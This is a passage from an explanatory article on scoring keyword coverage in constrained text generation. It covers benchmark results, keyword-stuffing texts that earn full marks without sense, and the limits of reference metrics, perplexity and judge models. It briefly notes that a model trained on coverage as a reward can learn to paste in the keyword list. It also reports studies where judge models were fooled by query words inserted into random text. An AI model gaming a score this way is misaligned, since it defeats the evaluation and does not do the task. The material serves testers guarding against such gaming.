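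Scores can also differ even when two papers use the same formula and dataset. Chen and Wan report a full-coverage rate of 84.17 percent for LLaMA2-13B-Chat on CommonGen, while *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* reports 55 percent. Chen and Wan sampled the model's words with some randomness, whereas the other researchers always took the most likely next word. Chen and Wan also accept any inflection, and the other paper's formula doesn't specify whether inflected forms count. Neither difference obviously explains a 29-point gap. To compare two models, a tester should run both with the same lists, prompt, generation settings and scoring code.

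### Ordered CommonGen

In the study that compared six prompts, Sakai and colleagues also introduced Ordered CommonGen, which requires the keywords to appear in the order of the list. They arranged each of 192 four-word sets from CommonGen-Lite in all 24 orders, which gave 4,608 lists. With six prompts per list, each model had to write 27,648 sentences. The program converts each sentence to lemmas and looks for the keywords one after another.

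If the words must appear in the order throw, dog, frisbee, catch, then "She would throw her dog a frisbee so he could catch it" is a valid answer. A sentence in which the dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it has all four words, but in the wrong order.

The table gives the percentage of sentences that contain all four words, first in any order and then in the listed order. The last column shows how often the words appeared in the listed order when the prompt did not require that order.

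| Model | All words, any order | All words, in order | In order without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.91 | 74.44 | 19.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.25 | 66.79 | 19.45 |
| GPT-4o | 96.70 | 53.34 | 23.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.74 | 34.14 | 25.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.26 | 40.71 | 43.13 |

The paper defines the any-order score as the average share of keywords included, but later discusses it as the share of sentences that contain every keyword. Its other figures fit the second meaning. The paper's "ordered rate" is the in-order score divided by the any-order score. For Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the 36 models, that is 74.44 / 98.91, or about 75 percent.

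The order rule separates models that score similarly on ordinary coverage. GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5 by 4 points when the words can appear in any order, but by 19 points when they must appear in the listed order. The rule also shows when a model reuses a stock sentence. Given the words dock, dog, jump and water in all 24 orders, Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, answered one of the prompts with "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" every time. Its full-coverage rate on those lists is 100 percent, but its in-order score is 1 in 24, or about 4 percent.

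Most models left out fewer words when asked to use them in a particular order. GPT-4o's any-order score rose by about 3 points and Gemma2-2B's by almost 11. Sakai and colleagues think the more explicit instruction encouraged the models to use the words.

At least one model managed each of the 4,608 lists with at least one prompt, so none of the orders was impossible. But for 33 of the 192 word sets, no single model managed all 24 orders. Models that reason before they answer may do better. With one of the prompts, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 84.70 percent in order, compared with 43.27 percent for GPT-4o-mini. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

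Across the 36 models, the average any-order score was 91 percent for lists of four nouns but only 37 percent for lists of four verbs. Four actions are probably harder to fit into one sentence than four objects. Some of the difference may also come from the lemmatizer, which can mistake a verb form for a noun or an adjective, as it seems to have done with "sewing" and "knitted".

The order rule does not check whether the sentence makes sense. Sakai and colleagues tested this by adding one worked example to the prompt, "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick," a pattern that satisfies the rule for any four words. With this example, Llama 3.1 405B's in-order score rose from 74.44 to 87.79 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 66.79 to 75.81 percent. Most of the other models scored lower with the example, and the researchers often found them writing natural sentences instead of copying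 the pattern.

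## How a text can reach full coverage without making sense

Adding words to a text can raise its coverage rate but almost never lowers it, because the matching program checks only whether each keyword occurs somewhere in the text. A writer who cares only about the score can therefore always reach full coverage by pasting in the keyword list.

### Why added words cost nothing

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) treats a required word as present if it occurs anywhere in the text. Let *c*(*y*) be the number of listed keywords that occur in a text *y*, let *n* be the number of keywords on the list, and let *y* + *z* be *y* followed by a space and another text *z*.

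1. A keyword that occurs in *y* also occurs in *y* + *z*, and so does a keyword that occurs in *z*. So *c*(*y* + *z*) is at least as large as *c*(*y*) and at least as large as *c*(*z*).
2. The list *L* contains every keyword, so *c*(*L*) = *n*, which is the maximum.
3. Therefore *c*(*y* + *L*) = *n* for every text *y*.

The bare list earns full marks, and so does any other text, good or bad, once someone pastes the list onto the end.

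Lu and colleagues use the same property to save work. Their program steers a model toward required words as the model writes. Once a word has appeared, the program can stop tracking it, because no later text can change the fact that it appeared.

Lemmatizers use context, so the surrounding words can sometimes affect whether a keyword counts. Adding a word beside "sewing", for example, could change whether it counts as a form of "sew". In a bare list, the program may also tag "throw" as a noun when the test requires a verb. A writer can avoid this with a two-word sentence such as "They throw."

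### Rules that restrict the text

The argument is based on a test with no other rules. Most rules a tester might add make adding text riskier, but a bare list of the keywords would still pass.

A maximum length does not exclude a bare list of the keywords, because the list is the shortest text that contains them all and so fits within any limit that a sensible answer could meet. A writer who has reached the limit must delete something to add a keyword, and may delete another keyword in the process. A minimum length excludes the bare list, but not the list followed by filler.

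Requiring the keywords to appear in a set order doesn't prevent copying, because the list is already in that order. A writer who adds the list to an existing text can paste it at the end if the program searches for the keywords one after another, as in Ordered CommonGen. If the program compares where each keyword first appears, the list has to go at the beginning.

Careless padding is risky when a test also forbids certain words, because the padding may contain one. Lu and colleagues point out that a violation is permanent, since no later text can remove the word. A bare list of the keywords avoids this risk unless the tester has banned one of them by mistake.

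A rule that each keyword must appear exactly once also penalizes some additions. The story about the baker (text A) uses 16 of its 20 keywords once each. Pasting in the whole list would make those 16 appear twice, but adding only the four missing words would satisfy the rule. If the test requires a certain number of sentences, the writer can put that many periods in the list.

These rules also reject texts that contain no keyword stuffing. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time, it included required keywords in 98 percent of cases, used a keyword the required number of times in 96 percent and avoided forbidden keywords in 95 percent, but it met sentence-count rules in only 73 percent. If these failures were independent, about 65 percent of texts would meet all four rules, and most of the rest would have the wrong number of sentences.

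Requiring a grammatical relation between keywords makes a test harder to game. Chen and Wan tested a constraint that names two words and the relation between them. For example, "worked" must belong to a relative clause that modifies "way", as in "She liked the way he worked." A bare list of keywords fails because it has no relative clauses. The constraint is hard to meet even without trying to game it, and GPT-4 met it in 49 percent of cases. A nonsensical sentence can still pass if it contains the required relation, as in "The soup liked the way he worked."

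Kutomanov's word-replacement test avoids the problem. Its program has the correct word for every position in the output, so it counts extra words as errors. This is possible only because the model doesn't compose any text. When a test leaves the wording open, there is no single right answer for a program to compare the text with.

### Six forms of keyword stuffing

The first four examples below use the keywords boat, dog, lamp, river, rope and wait. The fifth uses hammer, nail, saw and wood, and the last uses the four frisbee words from CommonGen. A program that accepts inflected forms gives full marks to every text except the fifth, which misses one keyword.

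| Form | Example | A rule that catches it | A rule that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | Boat, dog, lamp, river, rope, wait. | At most half of the words may be keywords | Maximum length |
| Good sentence with the missing words appended | The dog had to wait in the boat until dark. Lamp, river, rope. | No more than two keywords in a row | At most half of the words may be keywords |
| Words mentioned but not used | The boat is on the river, and this sentence also has the words dog, lamp, rope and wait. | No use of "word" or "words" | Grammar check |
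| Run-on of unrelated clauses | The dog has a lamp and the river has a rope and the boat can wait. | No more than one "and" in a sentence | No more than two keywords in a row |
| Word in the wrong sense | She saw the hammer hit her nail and ran into the wood. | Lemma matching, for "saw" only | Lemma matching, for "nail" and "wood" |
| Absurd scene | Two dogs are throwing frisbees at each other and catching them. | None of these | All of these |

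Small changes to a text can get around most of the rules that work. Jaroslawicz and colleagues reject any output with ten or more single words separated by commas, in order to catch bare lists. The same words on separate lines would pass, and a genuine report could fail because it named ten countries in a row. Their program also treats any output under 20 words as a refusal, which excludes a copied list only if it is shorter than that.

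Appended words are harder to catch because they can be a small part of the text. If the writer of text A adds "Candle, ladder, letter, sing" to the end, the coverage rate rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and the text grows from 80 words to 84. Its keyword density barely changes, and four words are too few to trigger the comma rule. A limit on consecutive keywords would catch this list, but not "and a candle, and also a ladder", where other words separate the keywords.

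A sentence that only mentions the keywords can be grammatical and even true. "This sentence has the words dog and lamp" accurately describes itself, but it isn't about dogs or lamps. Banning the word "words" would block that sentence but not "My favorite things are dogs, lamps and ropes." It would also reject a reasonable story about a child learning to read.

A writer can easily disguise a run-on sentence by replacing each "and" with a period. In "The dog has a lamp. The river has a rope. The boat can wait.", each sentence is grammatical, but the three are unrelated, and no rule that checks sentences one at a time can detect that.

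There is a large gray area between this and ordinary writing. Jaroslawicz and colleagues print a report by Grok 3, which was given a list of 500 keywords to include. The report describes an invented company, TechNova, that builds a battery factory, runs a pharmacy plan and has a chain of supercenters. It is readable because each business has its own section, but it is hard to imagine one company doing all three. The report also mentions "carbon netting strategies". In financial filings, netting usually means offsetting one debt against another, so the word probably appears here just because it was on the list.

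Whether a keyword is used in the wrong sense depends on which sense the tester intended. In the hammer sentence, "saw" is the past tense of "see", the nail is on a finger and the wood is a forest. A lemmatizer turns "saw" into "see", so it doesn't count as a match, but "nail" and "wood" still count because they are nouns in either sense. The sentence is coherent, and the list didn't specify carpentry. A tester who cares about the sense should put a short definition next to the keyword.

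The absurd scene is the sentence Dawson quotes, with "and catching them" added to cover the missing keyword. Its length, grammar and keyword density are normal. Rejecting it requires knowing that dogs can't throw and what kind of text the tester wants, because the same sentence would be fine in a cartoon script.

### Comparing the text with reference sentences

Another option is to compare the text with sentences that people wrote for the same keywords. Four scores are common:

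- **BLEU** measures how many of the text's short word sequences, usually of one to four words, also occur in the references. It penalizes texts that are too short.
- **ROUGE** measures shared words or sequences in relation to the length of both texts. ROUGE-1 uses single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.
- **METEOR** also matches stems, synonyms and paraphrases, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered.
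- **SPICE** turns each text into a set of objects, attributes and relations, such as "dog", "dog is brown" and "dog catches frisbee", and compares the sets.

BLEU and SPICE can each catch some nonsense that coverage misses. In Lin and colleagues' results, ConstLeven, which tended to string keywords into nonsense, came within one point of T5-Large on coverage. But it scored only 11.26 against 31.96 on BLEU with sequences of up to four words, and 20.05 against 28.86 on SPICE.

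Shared wording is a poor guide to shared meaning. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares a caption about a girl on a tennis court with one about a giraffe in a field. Both contain "standing on top of a", so metrics based on word sequences score them as similar. Two captions for the same picture, one about a pot of "diced veggies" and the other about a pan of "chopped vegetables", share no words.

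Keyword tests add another problem because every reference contains the keywords, so a bare list of them will match some of its words. ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. Against a 13-word reference, a list of four keywords scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 13), or 0.47, if the program ignores inflections. A list of 30 keywords against a 90-word reference scores 0.50. Appending missing keywords to a good text usually raises its ROUGE-1 score, because every added word is a match. BLEU is better at catching bare lists because it compares four-word sequences, and a list is unlikely to share any with a reference. But it also penalizes sensible texts that use different phrases.

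SPICE was meant to get past wording, but it gives credit for a list too. Anderson and colleagues made every noun count as an object even if the parser finds no relation for it. Take "A boy throws a frisbee and a dog catches it" as the only reference. It has five elements: boy, frisbee, dog, boy throws frisbee, and dog catches frisbee. The score is twice the number of matching elements divided by the total in both texts. A calculation by hand gives:

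| Text | Elements | Matches | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, frisbee, catch, throw | 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| A dog throws a frisbee and catches it. | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| A girl throws a frisbee in the park and a dog catches it. | 7 | 3 | 0.50 |

The only sensible text scores lowest, because it has a girl instead of a boy and adds a park. If the parser also treated "catch" and "throw" as nouns, the bare list would score 0.44 and drop below the sensible text, but the text in which the dog throws would still come first. With more references, the girl would be more likely to match one, and CommonGen's test set has about five references per list. Over many texts, SPICE ranks ordinary systems much better than this example suggests, though such a score can still be easy to game. When Anderson and colleagues compared captioning systems, SPICE's correlation with human judgments was 0.88, compared with 0.53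 for METEOR and 0.05 for BLEU with four-word sequences.

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, showed with news summaries that a text can score well on word overlap without making sense. They trained a model to predict which words of an article would appear in the reference summary, then copied runs of those words in the order of the article. The resulting strings of broken sentences outscored the leading summarization systems on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and came second on METEOR. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words rather than their spelling, also gave meaningless text a high score. A single period averaged about 0.89 against ordinary sentences, higher than any of the real summarizers.

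Anderson and colleagues warn that SPICE ignores fluency, as do scores based on word sequences, and assumes that captions are well formed. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the warning. Where the assumption fails, Anderson and colleagues suggest adding a fluency score such as surprisal, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model. That would probably catch a bare list, but good text can also be unlikely. In Chen and Wan's CommonGen results, GPT-4's sentences had a perplexity of 52.23, worse than the 46.28 of the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

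In the same results, the reference scores were misleading for one model. Falcon-7B-Instruct had the lowest coverage of the eight models and the worst perplexity (88.69), but it had the best BLEU and ROUGE-L scores of the six open models. Its BLEU score of 15.90 was close to GPT-4's 16.49. Perhaps it scored well because its sentences were short and plain, like the references.

References are even less useful for longer lists. Even with four or five keywords, people write different sentences. When Lin and colleagues scored each human sentence against the others for the same list, the average BLEU score was only 46.49 out of 100. With 20 keywords, two good writers may not even choose the same subject. A writer given the keywords for text A could instead write a mystery about a letter left under a candle. The two texts would score badly against each other, but a low score would mean only that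 the writers had different ideas. If the tester took the keywords from an existing paragraph, that paragraph can serve as a reference, but it is only one of many good answers. IFScale has no reference reports.

### The case for counting anyway

Coverage still directly measures whether a text includes the listed words, and no fluency or similarity score can replace it. If the instruction requires every word on the list, a text that leaves one out has failed, however well it reads. A low coverage rate is therefore good evidence of failure if the matching rule fits the instruction, but a high rate shows only that the text has met one of the requirements.

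Models told to write well seem to stuff keywords less than the argument above might suggest. Jaroslawicz and colleagues had a judge model rate the coherence of every report, including those their program rejected, so the filter cannot explain the result. Most models stayed coherent or declined only slightly as the list grew to 500 words. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini, which fell below 6 out of 10, the minimum for a plausible report. Their reports were short for the number of keywords, but so were Grok 3's, which remained coherent, so a crowded text can still make sense even though it is harder to write well.

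In Arize's rerun, GPT-5.5 stopped partway through a report that had to include every word on a list of 4,000. It wrote that it could not fit them in "while also maintaining a coherent professional business-report structure". Copying the list would have earned full marks and been much shorter than a proper report.

The prompt told the models not to "simply repeat the constraints", so these results do not show how the models would behave without that instruction. More importantly, the models were not rewarded for higher scores. When coverage is used as a training reward, a model can learn to repeat the list because doing so increases its reward.

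## Scoring coherence beside coverage

A tester who wants to catch nonsense needs a second score beside coverage. People can answer fixed questions about each text, a language model can measure how predictable the text is, or a judge model can grade it against a rubric, a scale that describes each score in writing. A person or judge model can also compare the text with one that a person wrote for the same keywords.

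The table shows how the baker story (text A), the bare list (B) and the run-on sentence (C) score on these measures. The human and rubric scores come from applying published criteria by hand, and the perplexity and comparison rows are estimates.

| Measure | A, the story | B, the bare list | C, the run-on sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rate | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human rating, overall (1 to 3) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
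| Perplexity | Ordinary | Very high | Fairly high |
| Rubric score (1 to 10) | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison with a person's complete story | May lose | Loses | Loses |

Text A scores best on all four measures. The measures differ in cost and in how well they detect nonsense that is harder to spot than B or C.

### Asking people

In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) asked human raters to judge CommonGen sentences from three systems. The raters answered four questions about whether each sentence was well formed, described a plausible scenario, included the keywords meaningfully, and did all three. "Yes" earned 3 points, "somewhat" 2 and "no" 1.

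A program that counts keywords cannot answer the question about meaningful use. A sentence gets only "somewhat" if it leaves out a keyword or if it includes them all but some do not belong. Text A would get a 2 on this question because it lacks four words. Text C would do reasonably well on form because it is grammatical, but it would get a 1 for plausibility.

| System | Well formed | Plausible | Keywords used meaningfully | Overall |
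|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 2.65 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.28 |
| NADO | 2.73 | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.54 |
| GeLaTo | 2.70 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.60 |

GeLaTo, the researchers' own system, guarantees that every keyword appears. Its coverage was 100 percent, but it averaged 2.73 out of 3 for meaningful use. A "somewhat" lowers a sentence's score by one point and a "no" lowers it by two, so between 13.5 and 27 percent of GeLaTo's sentences contained every keyword without fully satisfying the rater. This range is a direct but rough estimate of what the keyword count misses. Only one person rated each sentence, so the data can't be used to estimate how often two raters would have disagreed.

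### Perplexity

Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, needs neither raters nor reference sentences. It can distinguish systems with similar coverage scores. In *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025), all the generation methods included between 3.6 and 3.7 of four keywords on average, but their perplexities differed considerably. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* treats lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent and coherent text, though there is better evidence that perplexity reflects fluency than that it reflects coherence.

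Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested this by damaging 500 passages of 100 to 400 words in nine ways. As a control, they also paraphrased the passages without changing the meaning. They then measured how far each change moved a score away from its usual value for human text, in units of the normal variation between samples of human text. These are some of the results for perplexity, which they calculated with GPT-2:

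| Change to the passages | Shift in perplexity score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.4 |
| Repeated sentences | 62.4 |
| Shuffled words | 46.9 |
| Sentences from unrelated documents | 35.9 |
| Topic drift | 1.8 |
| Contradictions | 1.1 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 |

Perplexity should therefore catch text B, which resembles shuffled words, and probably text C. It would not catch a well-written story that contradicts itself, because contradictions changed the score less than harmless paraphrasing did.

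One reason may be that a single bad sentence has little effect on the average for a whole passage. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of stories that differed in one detail, such as whether Mary is a vegetarian before she orders a cheeseburger. When perplexity was measured on the cheeseburger sentence alone, every model tested gave that sentence a lower probability in the contradictory version. A tester can seldom use this method, because it requires knowing which sentence to check and having a consistent version of the same story.

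Perplexity also responds to features unrelated to quality. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that it tends to be higher for short texts and lower for repetitive ones, and that punctuation can change it a great deal. A single good sentence may therefore score worse than a dull page. The large shift that Liu and colleagues reported for repeated sentences is probably a fall in perplexity, which a tester would reward if they treated lower scores as better. It is safer to compare only texts of similar length and to check unusually low scores as well as high ones.

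Liu and colleagues propose a different measure, CHORD. It prompts a large language model to summarize each passage's meaning in one word, with attention to coherence and the order of ideas. CHORD takes the model's internal numerical state just before it would answer, and compares these states for a collection of generated texts with those for a collection of human ones. With a 27-billion-parameter model, it distinguished paraphrasing from all nine kinds of damage. CHORD produces one score for the whole collection, so it can help rank models but cannot find one nonsensical text among a hundred good ones.

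### IFScale's rubric

For IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues had o4-mini grade each business report from 1 to 10. Their rubric describes each score by how clear the sentences are, how well the argument flows, whether the report stays in one field of business, and which faults are typical. They instructed the model to ignore whether the facts are supported by evidence.

A 6, the lowest score for a plausible report, means that the main argument is present but some steps are missing. The description of a 3 includes "Sentences valid but stuffed with unrelated clauses", which fits text C closely. Text B would get a 1, for gibberish. The rubric would need some rewriting for stories, since the rule about fields of business is barely relevant to a story about a baker.

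Only o3 and o4-mini fell below 6 as the lists grew. Since o4-mini was also the judge, a preference for its own writing cannot explain the result.

However, the rubric is fairly tolerant of keyword stuffing, since it treats "buzzword stuffing" as the typical fault of a report that scores 7, a point above the threshold. The judge's prompt does not include the keyword list, so the judge cannot identify the required words. It could easily mistake a phrase like "carbon netting strategies", in the report about TechNova, for ordinary business jargon. The coherence results are good evidence that most models did not produce word salad, but much weaker evidence that they used every keyword sensibly.

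### What retries do to the coverage figure

IFScale retries bare lists, refusals and incoherent reports. It calculates coverage only from the reports that pass these checks, but averages coherence over all attempts. The average coherence of o3's reports can therefore be below the threshold of 6 even though the reports counted in its coverage rate met it.

Suppose a model has to include 100 keywords. In ten attempts, it writes six proper reports with 50 keywords each, copies the list three times and refuses once. There are at least three ways to score it:

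| Rule | Coverage rate |
|---|---|
| Average all ten attempts | 60% |
| Retry until there is a proper report | 50% |
| Count lists and refusals as zero | 30% |

The 50 percent figure measures how many of the keywords a proper report from this model contains. The 30 percent figure matters more to someone who plans to send each request only once. IFScale's rule is reasonable for studying how models write reports, but its published results omit the share of attempts that the program rejected, so a reader cannot convert one figure into the other.

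Retries can also change which proper reports remain. If reports crowded with keywords fail the coherence check more often, the program discards more of them and the coverage rate falls. Grabowski discusses a similar bias in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*. The DeepSeek paper warns against restarting interrupted answers from scratch, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption and become overrepresented.

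Picking the highest-scoring of several attempts raises the result. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, taking the best of five attempts let models handle one or two more constraints. Whatever rule they use, testers should report the number of attempts and the coverage rate for first attempts alone.

### CommonGen-Lite's combined score

CommonGen-Lite combines coverage and quality in one number. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's sentence with one that a person wrote for the same keywords, and picks the better one or declares a tie. For long keyword lists, this kind of comparison works better than measuring word overlap, because the two texts can be about different things.

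INK Lab's *CommonGen Leaderboard* multiplies three percentages to get the overall score: the share of sentences with every keyword, the share with every keyword in the right part of speech, and the share that win or tie against the human sentence. In the 2024 figures, Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, scored 0.8856 × 0.7644 × 0.1544 = 0.1045, or 10.45 percent.

The next table compares that model with Yi-6b-chat, another small open model, and with an imaginary system that always copies the list. The imaginary system's scores are calculated as if the part-of-speech program accepted every copied word and the judge always preferred the human sentence to a list. The last three rows combine the same figures in different ways.

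| | Llama-2-7b-chat | Yi-6b-chat | Copied list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every keyword present | 88.56 | 71.67 | 100 |
| Every keyword in the right part of speech | 76.44 | 63.56 | 100 |
| Win or tie against the human sentence | 15.44 | 22.11 | 0 |
| Overall score (product) | 10.45 | 10.07 | 0 |
| Average | 60.15 | 52.45 | 66.67 |
| Win-or-tie rate, if coverage is at least 70 | 15.44 | 22.11 | 0 |
| Win-or-tie rate, if coverage is at least 80 | 15.44 | Not ranked | 0 |

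The average is the worst choice because two perfect scores would make up for a zero, putting the copied list above all eight open models on the leaderboard. A product avoids this because a zero in any part makes the whole score zero.

A minimum coverage threshold also keeps the copied list at the bottom, and it is easier to explain. A system must cover enough keywords to qualify, and qualifying systems are then ranked only on quality. But the choice of threshold can change the ranking. Yi-6b-chat ranks above Llama-2-7b-chat if the minimum is 70 percent, but is disqualified if it is 80 percent. The tester should therefore set the threshold before seeing any results, based on how much a missing word matters in practice.

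The product ranks Llama-2-7b-chat slightly higher even though the judge preferred Yi-6b-chat's sentences more often. Yi-6b-chat's win-or-tie rate is 43 percent higher in relative terms, while Llama-2-7b-chat is 24 percent higher on coverage and 20 percent higher on part of speech, which multiply to a 49 percent advantage. But in the sample results in *commongen lite*, every sentence that fails on coverage also fails on part of speech, so a missing word lowers the score twice. Multiplying only the part-of-speech and win-or-tie rates gives 11.80 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 14.05 for Yi-6b-chat, which reverses the order.

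The 0.38-point gap is also too small to mean much. The leaderboard's percentages are consistent with 900 comparisons. With that many, the standard error of Llama-2-7b-chat's win-or-tie rate is about 1.2 points, and a change of that size would move its overall score by 0.8 points.

The judge's preference also depends on more than coherence. The prompt tells it to prefer sentences that use all the keywords with the correct part of speech, so coverage affects this part of the score too. When two sentences describe the same scene, the judge is told to prefer the simpler and shorter one. Llama-2-7b-chat's sentences averaged 16.06 words, compared with 13.32 for Yi-6b-chat and 12.84 for people, so it may have lost some comparisons because of length.

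A less obvious problem is that the product combines averages, so the sentences that include every keyword need not be the good ones. *commongen lite* prints 40 sentences from ten models. Four of the 32 sentences with every keyword beat the human sentence, as did two of the eight incomplete ones. One of those two was "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine", which the program marked incomplete because it lacked "sew". Llama-2-7b-chat's 28-word sentence for the same keywords was complete but lost to the human sentence.

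In an extreme case, a system could copy the list half the time and otherwise write a well-written sentence that omits a keyword but still beats the human one. It would score 50 percent on all three measures. The product would be 12.5, higher than either small model's score, even though no sentence was both complete and good. The tester can prevent this by checking each text separately and reporting the share that contains every keyword and meets the quality standard.

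### When the judge is wrong

Judge models can be poor at checking things that a program can count. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether answers followed several instructions on keywords, length, formatting and punctuation, then compared its verdicts with those of programs. An answer passed only if it followed every instruction.

| Instructions | Passed by the programs | Passed by the judge |
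|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten instructions, the judge passed about three times as many answers as the programs did, so at least 44 percent of answers passed when they should have failed. If the instructions succeeded or failed independently, those pass rates would mean that each instruction succeeded about 86 percent of the time according to the programs and 96 percent according to the judge. A moderate error on each instruction therefore becomes a very large one when every instruction has to pass. The experiment did not test coherence or look at keywords alone, but its results are a good reason to let a program count the keywords and to use a judge only for what the program cannot check.

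Keywords can also mislead a judge about the rest of the text. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3. Some passages were 100 random words with the query inserted among them, so the correct rating was 0. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26 percent of these passages a 3 ("perfectly relevant"). Longer prompts reduced the error, and the newer GPT-4o was mostly resistant.

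Relevance is not the same as coherence, but those passages closely resemble keyword stuffing. Judgments from the shortest prompt had also matched those of human raters fairly well on ordinary passages, so agreement on normal text is not enough to show that a judge will avoid overrating stuffed text. A sensible precaution is to hide the keyword list when the judge grades coherence, and to ask in a separate request whether the text uses the keywords meaningfully.

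Judges may also miss nonsense that is well written. de Langis and colleagues asked six open models to rate the coherence of their paired stories from 1 to 7. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 6.47 for the consistent stories and 4.61 for the contradictory ones. Qwen2.5 7B gave 6.63 and 6.61, so it hardly distinguished them. The models were better at noticing events that clashed with the setting than behavior that clashed with a character's personality. They would probably notice a dog throwing a frisbee more easily than a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones probably do better.

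A clear rubric does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote pairs of answers, one to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each answer separately. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7 percent of the 493 pairs, gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4 percent, and reversed the verdicts in 17.8 percent. Random guessing would get both right in 25 percent. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, so bad examples are unlikely to explain most of the errors, but this judge, too, was a small model.

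Being short may raise or lower a text's score, depending on the judge and the prompt. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that judges gave passages lower relevance ratings after summarization, even when the meaning stayed the same. CommonGen-Lite, however, instructs its judge to prefer shorter sentences.

### Controls a tester can run

The simplest control is to score the copied list as if it were a model's answer. It should score very high on coverage and very low on the combined score. If its combined score beats a real system's, the formula needs changing before anyone uses the results. The tester should also score a good text with its missing keywords pasted onto the end, because a judge may overlook four stray words after a sensible story. A third test is to score a sentence that only mentions the keywords. For the query "do goldfish grow", *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*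 used a sentence that gives the two terms as an example of word grouping.

The tester can check the judge in the same way, by damaging texts that the judge has already rated highly. *BabelJudge* (2026) shuffles sentences to see whether a judge notices the incoherence, and adds repeated sentences to see whether it rewards length. The score should fall in both cases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also includes changes that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases and extra blank lines. If a blank line changes the score as much as shuffled sentences do, small score differences between models are not evidence that one is better. When the judge compares two texts, the tester should run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same text both times.

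Reports should give length and keyword density with every coverage rate. For 20 required keywords, the density is 0.25 for text A, 1.00 for text B and 0.40 for text C. The density of 1.00 identifies text B as a bare list, but 0.40 isn't enough to reject text C, since a sensible paragraph crowded with keywords could have the same density.

Someone should also read a sample of the texts without seeing their scores. If 5 percent of the texts are nonsense, a random sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. Reading some of the texts with the highest coverage and density also helps, because keyword stuffing is most likely there. If a second person rates part of the same sample, the tester can see how often people disagree, and therefore how much agreement to reasonably expect from a judge model.

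## Raising coverage by revision and forced decoding

A developer can raise a model's coverage rate without training it, either through revision or by changing the decoding. In revision, the model writes a draft, a check finds the missing keywords, and the model rewrites the draft to include them. Decoding is the procedure that picks each word from the probabilities the model assigns, and a developer can change it to favor or force the keywords. Both methods raise coverage a great deal, but their effect on the text depends on what else they check.

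### A revision loop on the baker story

The baker story (text A) covers 16 of its 20 keywords. A simple revision loop would treat it like this:

1. The model writes the story.
2. A counting program finds that candle, ladder, letter and sing are missing.
3. The model receives its own story and the four missing words, and rewrites the story to include them.
4. The program counts all 20 keywords again, because a rewrite can lose words that the draft had. If any are missing, the loop returns to step 3, up to a fixed number of rounds.

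The model could leave the story alone and add a sentence at the end:

> There was also a candle, a ladder and a letter, and someone began to sing.

Or it could rework the second half:

> Her dog liked to wait at the kitchen window, and he barked when he heard her open the door and sing to him. She lit a candle and put the loaves on the table, where her neighbor had left a letter asking to borrow the ladder.

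Both versions contain all 20 keywords, so the loop stops after either one. The added sentence is easier to write, since nothing else in the story has to change.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, had a single model write a draft, criticize it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. They created CommonGen-Hard as one test of this method. For the feedback step, they prompt the model to identify missing keywords and judge whether the sentence makes sense. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the sentence is "The horse catches the lasso and rides on it," and the sample feedback is that "animal" is missing and that a horse cannot do this.

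The researchers report these results for 200 lists:

| Model | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 28% | 37% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 44% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 45% |

The gains are statistically significant for ChatGPT and GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. The average score across the three models rose most in the first round, from 29.0 to 40.3 percent, then reached 46.7 percent in the second and 49.7 percent in the third.

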